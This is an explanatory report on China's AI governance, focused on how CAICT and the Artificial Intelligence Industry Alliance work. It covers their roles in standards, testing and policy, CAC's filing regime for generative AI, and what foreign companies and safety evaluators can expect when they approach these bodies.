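# CAICT and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance as Contacts for Foreign AI Companies and Evaluators

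## Who governs AI in China, and where the two bodies fit

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research and testing institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It helps the ministry with policy and standards, and it tests products for companies, including AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an association of Chinese AI companies, universities and institutes, and CAICT runs its secretariat. Naying Hu, who works on safety and governance at CAICT, also heads the governance group of AIIA's safety committee, according to a profile on the AI Standards Hub, a British website about AI standardisation.

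Neither body can order a developer to do anything. A foreign company or safety evaluator might still approach them first, because a developer can speak only for itself and has commercial secrets to protect, and the authorities that write the rules are hard to reach from abroad. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a mid-2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, that throughout the system the people best placed to deal with Americans often hold little real power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with outsiders. CAICT and AIIA are among the more accessible but less powerful bodies.

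### Which authorities can bind a developer

China has no single AI law. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning commission, told a press conference on 3 November 2026 that the government would speed up work on comprehensive legislation. For now, developers must follow general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, as well as narrower measures on particular technologies. The most important of these measures for language models is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which several agencies issued jointly in July 2023. Article 16, in the text held by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, divides supervision among the authorities for cyberspace, planning, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting and publishing, each within its own functions.

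In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads. It is the main author and enforcer of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also runs the compulsory registration and testing of models before release. Its political weight comes from also being the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. For most of the past five years, CAC focused on political content. Sheehan says that in roughly the last two years, it and its subordinate bodies have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks, agents and loss of human control. But CAC has little experience of technical discussions with foreign officials.

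MIIT promotes the industrial use of AI and organises much of the standards work. It co-signs CAC's regulations, and its subordinate institutes, including CAICT, do much of the technical work behind them. MIIT can also take the lead on a rule. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* covers the trial measures on the ethics review of AI research that MIIT issued with nine other agencies on 3 April 2026. Developers therefore have reason to care what MIIT thinks, even though CAC controls access to the public market.

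The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, coordinates AI policy across government and leads the state plan for spreading AI through the economy. Nobody has published the terms of its coordinating role, and Sheehan is unsure how well the coordination works, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leadership on where the science is heading and funds large projects. It pushed early for ethics reviews, but MIIT took over when the idea became a regulation. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles diplomacy through its arms control department and has no domestic power over model developers. The Ministry of Public Security, which polices network security, and the Ministry of Commerce, which controls exports, have smaller roles.

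This division leaves a gap that matters particularly to safety evaluators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls it an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington as well as Beijing. Chinese technical institutes can assess models but cannot set national-security priorities, while the agencies with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate the most capable models. No Chinese body both specialises in severe risks from such models and has the power to act on its findings. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes CAICT, does not fill the gap because it does no testing itself.

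### A public institution and a state-guided alliance

CAICT is a *shiye danwei*, or "public institution", a category with no exact Western equivalent. The state sets up these bodies with public assets to provide a service, and most Chinese universities and public hospitals have the same status. A public institution under a ministry carries out the ministry's work without being a department of it. Unlike a regulator, CAICT helps draft official documents but does not issue the binding ones. Its *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of its services, describes the academy as a research institution directly under MIIT and credits it with leading support for the drafting of 17 national and 112 ministerial documents since 2013, all issued by the ministry or the central government. The same catalogue offers companies testing, certification and consulting, which a Western reader would expect from a private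 laboratory. This dual role makes CAICT well informed, but it also means that CAICT advises the ministry on standards while selling services to companies that may want to meet those standards.

Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, describe Chinese industry alliances such as AIIA as platforms through which the state brings local governments, universities and companies together. They found that the state in some cases used AIIA to pick the companies that would receive subsidies. An independent trade association, by contrast, takes its direction from its members and lobbies the government for them. AIIA is perhaps easier to misread than CAICT because companies join it, sit on its committees and work on shared documents, as they would in a trade association anywhere.

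Recent meetings fit that account. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister who chairs AIIA's strategic committee, attended the alliance's February 2026 plenary along with a serving ministry official and CAICT's president, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. At the next plenary, in April, an MIIT official set out the ministry's five priorities for the industry. Companies have their own reasons to attend, so none of this makes AIIA a mere front for the ministry. But a foreign party that talks to the alliance should assume that the ministry will hear about it.

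### Evaluation, certification, licence, filing

English-language accounts often do not distinguish between these four, and a company that confuses them can pay for a certificate that does not permit it to launch.

| Procedure | What it is | Who does it | Do the generative AI rules require it before public release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of a system or organisation against stated criteria | Institutes such as CAICT, other laboratories, or the developer itself | Only the security assessment |
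| Certification | A written statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard | A testing or certifying body | No |
| Licence | Permission without which an activity is unlawful | The authority for that activity, such as MIIT for telecommunications | Not as such; the type of business may need one |
| Filing | Entry of a service in CAC's register | CAC, through its local offices | Yes, for services that can shape public opinion |

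For generative AI, a "filing" with CAC is closer to an approval than to routine paperwork. Asia Society describes CAC's system as the primary clearance mechanism for such services, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that CAC may take down public services that have not completed the filing. A CAICT evaluation cannot replace it, but a company might still want one to convince customers or to find faults before the regulator does.

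### National, ministry and group standards

Chinese standards also have several levels. National standards carry the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended. Ministries can issue industry standards for their own sectors, and associations can issue group standards. Chinese law treats both as voluntary. The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型* (2025), for example, is a recommended national standard whose second part sets out metrics and methods for testing how well large models understand and generate content.

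AIIA works mostly in the lower layers. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that AIIA cooperates with MIIT/TC01, a ministry committee, and CCSA/TC602, a committee of the communications standards association. MIIT also works in the upper layer. In June 2024 it issued the guidelines for the national system of AI standards jointly with CAC's office, the NDRC and the national standards administration, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

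A recommended standard is voluntary in itself, but a regulator can adopt it as the benchmark for a compulsory procedure, which makes it risky for companies to ignore. This has happened with the national standard on the safety of generative AI services. By contrast, the practice guides from the secretariat of the same standards committee remain guidance on how to comply, as Morrison Foerster, another law firm, points out.

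### What a service must do before public release

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, but they do cover one offered through an API, because Article 22 includes that route in its definition of a provider. Article 17, as summarised by the Library of Congress (2023), also requires any service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm under the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. Algorithm filing is separate from the register of generative AI services and predates it. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces the filing requirement to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on synthetic content;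 the 2023 rules extend it to companies that supply the technology behind such a service.

The reference text for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which comes from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and has been in force since 1 November 2025. According to its introduction, the standard is meant to support filing, registration, testing and evaluation. The English version is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's output must be free of all 31 risks.

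An appendix describes how to test this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. Each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk at least 20. Two more banks need at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, so that a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

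The standard also sets limits for training data. A provider must not collect from a source in which more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, testers read at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. They also run an automated check on a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be clean. Providers may use foreign data if they combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio. CSET's editors question how far anyone can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

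The more important limit for a foreign safety evaluator is that the list of risks omits cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and help with building weapons. A filed service has therefore passed a test of content, and its place on the register is poor evidence about frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models. TC260 covers those dangers in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published with the national computer emergency team in September 2025. The framework is a taxonomy of risks and is not legally binding. According to Sheehan, it now serves as the plan for new technical standards, many of them led by a new TC260 working group on AI safety, so the content of the compulsory test may change.

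After completing its assessment, a company applies through the local cyberspace office. A service that runs on its own model must be filed with CAC, while an application that just calls a model already on the register needs only local registration. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed with CAC and 955 applications had been registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so registrations are growing faster than filings. The time needed varies by place. At a February 2026 press conference, Beijing officials said filing took an average of two months in the city, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced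 to 2 months* (2026).

After launch, the service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page. App stores check compliance before they list a service, and in November 2026 Apple added a page where developers declare compliance for apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. AI companion services face an extra security assessment once they pass thresholds such as one million registered users.

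Foreign companies can get their AI services filed. Apple Intelligence was among Shanghai's newly filed services in July 2026, according to a related headline on the page of Yicai's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026). For most foreign companies, it is probably easier to build on a Chinese model already on the register and then register the application. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* calls "local-first" the de facto principle for public-facing AI services in China.

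### Other technical bodies

CAICT shares this field with other bodies, including one in its own ministry. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), also a public institution under MIIT, is listed first among the 41 organisations that drafted GB/T 45654. The list also includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and several universities, but not CAICT. The order of names in a Chinese standard is only a rough guide to who did the work, but CESI is the better first contact for questions about what the filing test requires.

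The computer emergency team, CNCERT, is second on the list and answers to CAC, which makes it the technical body closest to the regulator. The list also includes a state certification centre for cybersecurity and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than most on frontier risk, with a risk management framework published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also evaluates models, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, and Asia Society expects this to make its participation in official exchanges awkward.

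## How CAICT is organised and what it does for the ministry

The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications founded CAICT in 1957 as a research academy, and it worked on telecommunications before it took up AI. According to a member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, it became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and of MIIT in 2008. Its earlier English name, China Academy of Telecommunication Research (CATR), appears in older documents. It had its present name by March 2016, the date of the Boao Forum's *CAO Shumin* (2016), a short biography of its then president. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Academy of Telecommunications Technology*, the equipment maker Datang also traces its academy to 1957 and to an institute with almost the same original name. Datang, which sells telecom equipment,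 and CAICT, which tests it, are therefore probably descended from the same institute.

CAICT helped to lead the promotion of 5G and also judged the network equipment, a pattern it later followed in AI. MIIT, the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a group to promote 5G, and Cao Shumin chaired it while she was president of CAICT. The government also ran trials to check whether network equipment met technical standards. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile of CAICT from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, calls the academy a key technical certifier in those trials.

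By then CAICT was doing much more than telecom research. Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and sat on working groups of TC260, the committee that later wrote the standard for CAC's compulsory test. CAICT was also one of the outside technical bodies authorised to take part in security reviews of network products. It published white papers on big data, blockchain, cybersecurity and the safety and ethics of AI. DigiChina reads these papers partly as an attempt by MIIT to claim a role in new technologies while other agencies were doing the same.

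### Leaders, laboratories and money

CAICT's leaders usually hold several posts. Liu Duo, who became president in 2016, also chaired an alliance of industrial internet companies and was a vice chair of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), according to *Liu Duo*, a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Wang Zhiqin, a CAICT vice president, was also a CCSA vice chair in 2024. A company that joins a Chinese standards meeting may therefore find CAICT people chairing it as well as taking part.

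Some CAICT staff also move up into the ministry. ITU's *YU Xiaohui* describes Yu as the academy's chief engineer, with more than 23 years of research on communications strategy, policy and networks. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (2026) reports that Yu opened a telecommunications exhibition in Beijing in September 2026 as a vice minister of MIIT and called for faster integration of AI into communications networks. Yu's move from CAICT to the ministry that supervises it is probably a better sign of the academy's access than anything it publishes about itself.

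Below the leadership, CAICT has specialised institutes and laboratories. Its AI Institute tests AI systems, and its Internet Law Research Center works on legislation. Its testing and certification business uses the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs, known in Chinese as the Taier laboratory. The ITU recognised it as a testing laboratory in October 2022, according to *中国信通院*, DoNews's running list of news about the academy. CAICT also has a company in Baoding, near Beijing, that commercialises its research. A company profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin lists its test centres for 5G, connected devices, vehicles and energy equipment, along with technical platforms that support regulators.

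CAICT describes itself, in a profile held by the mobile equipment suppliers' association GSA, as "a specialized think-tank for the government" and a platform for innovation in industry. Its customers include both governments and companies. CAICT's 2021 service catalogue lists testing and advice for companies, help with planning an AI industry strategy, and a service for governments that monitors their local 5G industry. The catalogue's chapter on vehicles names the carmaker Changan as a testing client.

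It is unclear how much of CAICT's income comes from such work. In April 2026, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, another public institution under MIIT, published an annual budget (*2026年度部门预算*) with separate tables for total income and state funding. A similar document for CAICT is hard to find, as is a reliable figure for the size of its staff. Knowing the share of its income that comes from test fees would show how much CAICT depends on the companies it assesses.

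### How a white paper becomes policy

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's stated priorities then define the problem and limit the possible answers. Think tanks, scholars, companies and journalists debate solutions, and finally the party and state agencies write the rules. Ideas can move between the layers in both directions. CAICT belongs mainly to the third layer, where Sheehan calls it particularly influential, but it also has a role in the fourth. CAC often draws on experts from think tanks under other ministries when it drafts regulations, and it has worked closely with CAICT's staff.

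In theory, CAICT's work within MIIT's own field moves from white paper to ministry document in a set order. CAICT publishes a white paper that defines a problem, and its experts help turn the definition into a draft standard with measurable criteria. A few companies then try a test based on these criteria, and the ministry may adopt the result in a document of its own. The white paper on trustworthy AI is the best-known example, though it did not follow this order exactly.

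CAICT wrote it with JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of the e-commerce company JD, and released it during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2021, as He reported in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021). Trustworthy AI, in this sense, is AI that does what its makers intend and that people can check. The paper names five characteristics:

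- reliability and human control
- transparency and explainability
- protection of data
- clear responsibility
- diversity and inclusiveness

The preface to CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) opens with Xi's remark at a Politburo study session in October 2018 that AI must be secure, reliable and controllable. It then discusses the G20's 2019 AI principles and EU and US policies. This fits Sheehan's funnel well because CAICT took its political goal from the top leadership, found foreign precedents, and spent the rest of the paper on methods.

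Among technical methods, CAICT and JD recommended wider use of federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their raw data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to make any one person's record hard to pick out. They also recommended more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The call for caution is notable for 2021, but the paper was mainly concerned with stability, explainability and fairness, and is not an early plan for testing frontier risk.

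The principles were not very new. In MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), Sheehan found that they matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and came close to the OECD's definition. More unusually, CAICT had already begun to test products. It opened its first official Trustworthy AI evaluation in April 2021, three months before the white paper, and invited Chinese companies to submit their systems. In November, working with AIIA, it issued the first certificates, for facial recognition systems.

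So the pilot came before the white paper that explained it. CAICT may have wanted the paper to provide a wider justification for a programme already under way, though the dates alone don't show this. They do suggest that a foreign reader who waits for a CAICT white paper may learn of a new test some months late.

### What came of the white paper

Soon afterwards, CAICT's approach may have made its first appearance in government policy. In September 2021 CAC and eight other bodies, including MIIT, issued a three-year plan for governing internet algorithms, with new references to trustworthy algorithms. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, thought that these additions probably came from the ministries that issued the plan with CAC. MIIT's leadership had not yet issued its own policy document on trustworthy AI. Sheehan suggested watching for one, because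 it would show that CAICT's approach had real backing.

That backing came slowly and mostly through standards. MIIT's joint *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (June 2024) cover standards for AI and for its use in industry. Later that year MIIT created an AI standards committee and gave its secretariat to CAICT. The committee's founding plan lists "trustworthy governance" and the ethics of science and technology among its priorities. By this measure, the idea entered the ministry's work more than three years after the white paper.

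The white paper's own contribution is harder to judge. Xi had already called for reliable and controllable AI in 2018, and "trustworthy AI" was a common phrase in Europe and the United States, so shared vocabulary is little evidence of the paper's influence. The committee's location is stronger evidence of CAICT's influence, but it may reflect CAICT's decades of work on telecom standards as much as the white paper.

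The ministry also did not make CAICT's tests compulsory. In 2022 Sheehan expected the approaches of CAC and CAICT to complement each other, with CAC requiring companies to explain their algorithms and CAICT probably supplying the tools for deciding what counts as an explanation. But CAC's test for generative AI is based on the TC260 standard, whose drafters do not include CAICT.

Foreign readers can easily give such papers too much weight. The OECD's database of AI policies has an entry headed *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025) alongside government initiatives, although the paper is not binding. Other CAICT white papers have little to do with regulation. One from February 2022, included in CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*, surveys the software frameworks that developers use to build AI and describes Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore in detail. A white paper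 is a better sign of coming policy when CAICT is also running a test or drafting a standard on the same subject.

### MIIT/TC1, the ministry's AI standards committee

MIIT announced its AI Standardization Technical Committee (MIIT/TC1, or TC01 in some sources) in December 2024. TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reports that it has 41 members, including senior staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The chair is Zheng Zhiming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

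The committee writes industry standards. MIIT's plan for setting it up (*工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*) divides the work into five areas: common terms and testing methods, the data and computing that support AI, models, the operation of AI systems, and safety. Safety includes identifying risks, ethics, data security and information security. Under the plan, the committee should also work with industry alliances, associations, large companies and local governments to get companies to adopt the standards, and should seek a larger role in international standards bodies.

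Under the same plan, CAICT hosts the secretariat and provides its funding and working conditions. Running the secretariat gives CAICT some influence over the committee's agenda. At the committee's meeting on 31 December 2025, Secretary-General Wei Kai reported on the year's standards, and Wang Yuntao, who directs the secretariat's office, presented a research report proposing directions for future work. Wang had earlier given a talk on Chinese AI policy, *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, under the names of both CAICT and AIIA. An outsider with a comment on a draft is likely to find the secretariat more useful than the chair.

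SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that the committee had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups after one year. By 30 December 2025, 88 standards had passed review in a working group and 52 were waiting for MIIT's approval. As the secretariat, CAICT can guide a draft through the process, but MIIT decides whether to issue it.

MIIT/TC1 shares the early review of drafts with CCSA/TC602, the AI committee of the communications standards association, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications*. Wen Ku, who chairs the association, is also an adviser to MIIT/TC1. SESEC sees possible competition between MIIT/TC1 and SAC/SC42, a committee under China's market regulator. SC42 had developed more than 80 national and sector standards for AI by July 2025 and has considerable influence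 in the matching international committee.

MIIT/TC1 has a reason to hurry, because a ministry should not write an industry standard where a recommended national standard already exists, according to CCSA's (2024) summary of the rules. Nor should it write one for technical requirements that cut across ministries and industries. Much of AI does cut across industries, so the boundary between industry and national standards is open to argument. A foreign company should check both committees before deciding which draft to follow.

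### Can the adviser also sell the test?

One objection to CAICT's mix of roles is that it can profit from its own advice. A new standard can create demand for a new test, and the people who shape the criteria know in advance what the test will require. A company might also buy an evaluation mainly to stay on good terms with an institute that has influence with the ministry. Sheehan warned that the first facial recognition certificates could become "bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an institution uses its official position to collect fees without adding much value.

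A robot test shows how closely the roles can overlap. At the December 2025 meeting, MIIT/TC1 announced that a standard for testing embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body) was ready for approval but not yet published. CAICT's AI Institute had already based a first round of tests on it. Six companies completed the tests, which covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot. The draft had also become a project at the ITU. CAICT and the six companies would therefore have had practice with the test before other companies could read the final standard.

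According to CCSA, Chinese industry standards may not set requirements for certification, licensing or official approval, and nobody may use them to restrict competition. MIIT/TC1 therefore cannot write a standard that requires companies to buy a CAICT certificate. But the prohibitions CCSA lists do not stop an institute from helping to write a standard and then charging for tests against it. They also do not cover the informal pressure on a company that wants to please the ministry.

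One argument for the arrangement is that regulators without technical staff can struggle to understand what they regulate. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss the algorithms they had filed, the officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so the companies resorted to metaphors and simple language. CAICT's staff regularly handle products and can tell officials which requirements a laboratory can measure. The robot test also lets the committee correct the standard before the ministry issues it if a scenario proves too easy or two runs give different results.

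This is a good reason for people who write standards to take part in testing, but a weaker one for CAICT to sell certificates, since it could run pilots at public expense and leave commercial tests to other laboratories. None of the published accounts shows that CAICT relaxed a criterion for a paying customer, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the temptation is without its income figures. It is sensible to trust CAICT's criteria as a guide to the ministry's thinking, and to ask for the full method and results before relying on one of its certificates.

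In 2018 CAICT was among the bodies that could take part in government security reviews of network products, so a foreign company that submits a product for a voluntary CAICT test may be showing it to an institute that also has a role in compulsory reviews. There is no public evidence that CAICT passes results from its voluntary tests to those reviews, but a company should still specify in the contract who may see the product, the test data and the report.

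## How the alliance is run and who belongs to it

AIIA held its founding congress on 13 October 2017, but the government had been planning such a body for more than a year. Luong and Arnold trace it to a 2016 NDRC plan for AI and the internet, which offered central and local resources to help set up an alliance. In its national AI plan of July 2017, the State Council also called on companies, universities and research institutes to form one. The organisers had already held their first preparatory meetings in June, according to an early presentation by Wang.

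The NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and CAC backed the alliance. Accounts differ on who founded it. Luong and Arnold credit a group of institutions led by these four agencies, while according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a draft AIIA pledge with a short introduction, CAICT led the group. Both accounts can be true if the agencies sponsored the alliance and CAICT organised it. CESI, MIIT's other standards institute, was also a founding institution.

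Senior officials publicly backed the alliance at its inauguration. Lin Nianxiu, a deputy director of the NDRC, said companies and institutes urgently needed to unite, as Cheng reported in *China calls for AI alliance* (2017). Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, promised strong support for AIIA's role in carrying out the national AI plan. But the officials SESEC names at the February 2026 plenary all came from MIIT or had retired from it, so the alliance is now probably closer to MIIT than to its other three sponsors.

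AIIA's legal status is less clear than its political backing. New America calls it "pseudo-official", and Luong and Arnold describe what it does without saying whether it is a legal entity separate from CAICT. A company that pays a membership fee or shares confidential material needs to know who is bound by the agreement, so it should ask which entity will sign the contract and issue the invoice.

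### The council and the secretariat

The organisation chart in Wang's presentation, from early 2018, shows a general meeting of members, a council, a steering committee, an expert committee, a secretariat and ten working groups. Council seats belong to organisations, so a company keeps its seat when its representative changes jobs. China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator, announced in October 2017 that it had been elected as a vice-chair.

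Members may have little choice in such an election. Luong and Arnold write that a government sponsor typically sets up a Chinese industry alliance, helps fund it and supervises its decisions. Before choosing a membership level, an applicant should ask for AIIA's charter to see who nominates the chair and the council, and whether ordinary members have a vote.

CAICT staff do much of the alliance's daily work. Wang Aihua is both a deputy secretary-general of AIIA and a deputy chief engineer of CAICT. Wei Kai, the secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, also heads AIIA's general group and presented the alliance's annual report at the February 2026 plenary. A vice president of CAICT's AI Institute hosted the plenary's opening ceremony.

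CAICT also has a large say in the alliance's plans. Yu Xiaohui, still CAICT's president at the time of the plenary, set out five tasks for AIIA in 2026, including a national platform for testing and validation.

In 2025 AIIA added the strategic committee that Wang Jiangping chairs. One of its vice-chairs, Gao Tongqing, comes from China Mobile, another state-owned operator.

### Grades of membership

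AIIA has three grades: vice-chair, council member and ordinary member. The numbers show how the alliance has grown:

| Date of the count | Vice-chairs | Council members | Ordinary members | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2017 | 14 | 140 | 87 | 241 | Wang |
| June 2019 | 29 | more than 125 | more than 250 | more than 400 | New America |
| 26 March 2020 | 28 | 189 | 350 | 567 | Luong and Arnold |
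| 3 February 2026 | not given | not given | not given | 1,439 | SESEC |

In the alliance's first weeks, more than half of its members had the middle grade. By 2020 about three in five were ordinary members, so a council seat had become more of a distinction. The alliance has kept growing, and 337 organisations joined in 2025. Luong and Arnold list the grades but not their fees or voting rights, which a company would need to know before deciding whether to pay for a higher one.

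Most members are companies. On the 2020 list, Luong and Arnold counted 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government bodies. They estimated that 311 of the companies had fewer than 50 employees. Of all the members, 244 were based in Beijing.

New America's 2019 account lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the vice-chairs, the alliance's top grade, along with Tsinghua and two other universities. State-owned enterprises were about a ninth of all the companies on the 2020 list but nearly half of those at vice-chair level, among them China Mobile and two large defence and electronics groups. State-owned enterprises and government bodies together made up 19 percent of the council members and 9 percent of the ordinary members.

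Luong and Arnold infer that AIIA's work is likely to follow the central government's priorities where these differ from what companies want. They also note that state-owned enterprises do not obey every order from above. China Mobile sells AI services and has commercial interests, so a state-owned vice-chair may sometimes argue for the industry.

### How a committee starts

AIIA had ten working groups in early 2018 and 45 in February 2026. The early groups dealt with general subjects such as policy, standards, intellectual property and international cooperation, while newer ones often serve a single industry. In 2025 the alliance formed groups for agriculture, smart ports and companies that supply AI applications. It also upgraded a working group on software engineering to a committee, which suggests that committees rank higher.

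A media company, Beijing Cike Culture Media, is one of the joint leaders of the alliance's committee for the entertainment industry, according to Caijing's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026). The company's representative promised to contribute practical experience and advance early research on standards. Nearly 200 people from talent agencies, video platforms, AI companies, research institutes and law firms attended the committee's founding meeting in Beijing on 3 September 2026.

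The committee also has a panel of experts. The chair, Bi Maning, is a former deputy director of a security evaluation centre under the Ministry of Public Security, and the chief expert is a law professor at Peking University. Two of the four deputy chairs come from CAICT, one is Cike's head of legal affairs and one works for a film editors' society.

AIIA also named "core units" for the committee, including Tencent Video, iQiyi, Kuaishou, SenseTime and MiniMax, as well as film producers, talent agencies and three law firms. A company can therefore become a core unit of a new committee without being a vice-chair of the whole alliance, especially if it knows the industry better than CAICT does. CAICT still has a strong position on the committee. Shi Lin, who runs the safety governance department of CAICT's AI Institute, is one of the committee's deputy chairs and presented the preparations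 and the work plan.

### The safety governance committee

AIIA has worked on safety since it began, although at first this mainly meant product security. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the relevant body appears as the "Security" working group on the organisation chart from early 2018. That January, the alliance held two workshops on developing and evaluating AI security products. The chart shows no safety governance committee, so the present one must have been created later.

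CAICT helps lead the committee through Naying Hu, who heads its governance group. Shi Lin heads a separate safety governance department in CAICT's AI Institute. The committee and the department have easily confused names, but the department's staff answer to CAICT, while the committee is part of the alliance and member companies can take part in it.

At its February 2026 plenary, the alliance released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark, which tests large models. It also published a report on security practices for AI in industry and another on algorithm governance, which proposes a framework based on transparency, data protection, fairness and content control. SESEC credits all three to the alliance as a whole rather than to a particular committee.

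A foreign safety evaluator therefore needs to know who within the alliance is responsible for a document. A member company may have supplied a case study for a report without influencing the benchmark. The evaluator should ask who chose the test questions, who ran the models and who can correct an error. Writing to Hu or Shi would probably get better answers than writing to the alliance's general contact address.

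### How a specification takes shape

AIIA published 58 technical specifications in 2025, more than one a week. Few companies have the staff to follow that many, so a member has to choose its working groups carefully. "Technical specification" is SESEC's term, so a company that needs a formal group standard should check whether a given document is one.

One of the alliance's first projects was a specification for testing smart speakers. AIIA held a workshop on the standard and the evaluation on 27 October 2017, two weeks after its founding, and a second on the specification on 28 November. A separate workshop between those dates covered speech service platforms. Such workshops are the best time for a speaker manufacturer to object that a test is impractical or favours a rival's design, because the criteria are still open, whereas a company can do little more than comply with the finished text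 or ignore it.

The alliance also takes written comments on some drafts. It released a draft self-discipline pledge on 31 May 2019 and accepted comments from members and the public until 30 June. AIIA therefore sometimes consults people outside its membership, although a pledge is a different kind of document from a technical standard. Under the draft, the alliance would revise and interpret the pledge.

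A specification can gain influence after publication if a public authority adopts it. Two of the 30 group standards issued by the Shenzhen Internet of Things Industry Association became local standards in Shenzhen, according to *【喜报】深圳市物联网产业协会正式成为工信部人工智能标准化技术委员会（MIIT/TC1）成员单位* (榴莲, 2026). Most of the others evidently did not, so a company cannot count on a group standard becoming official policy.

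The obvious next step after AIIA is the ministry's own committee, MIIT/TC1. Large companies have an advantage because they can argue their case in both bodies. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were all vice-chairs of AIIA in 2019, and all four have staff on MIIT/TC1. According to TechNode, Huawei's member is the director of its standardisation department. A small foreign subsidiary that attends only AIIA's workshops may win a change there and then lose it at MIIT/TC1.

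### Foreign members

Foreign companies have belonged to AIIA, though in small numbers. Luong and Arnold counted 27 subsidiaries of companies headquartered outside China and one joint venture among the 511 corporate members on the member list of 26 March 2020. The joint venture is probably Shanghai Fanuc, an industrial robot maker owned by Japan's Fanuc and the state-owned Shanghai Electric. Luong and Arnold mention Shanghai Fanuc as an example of a member focused on AI.

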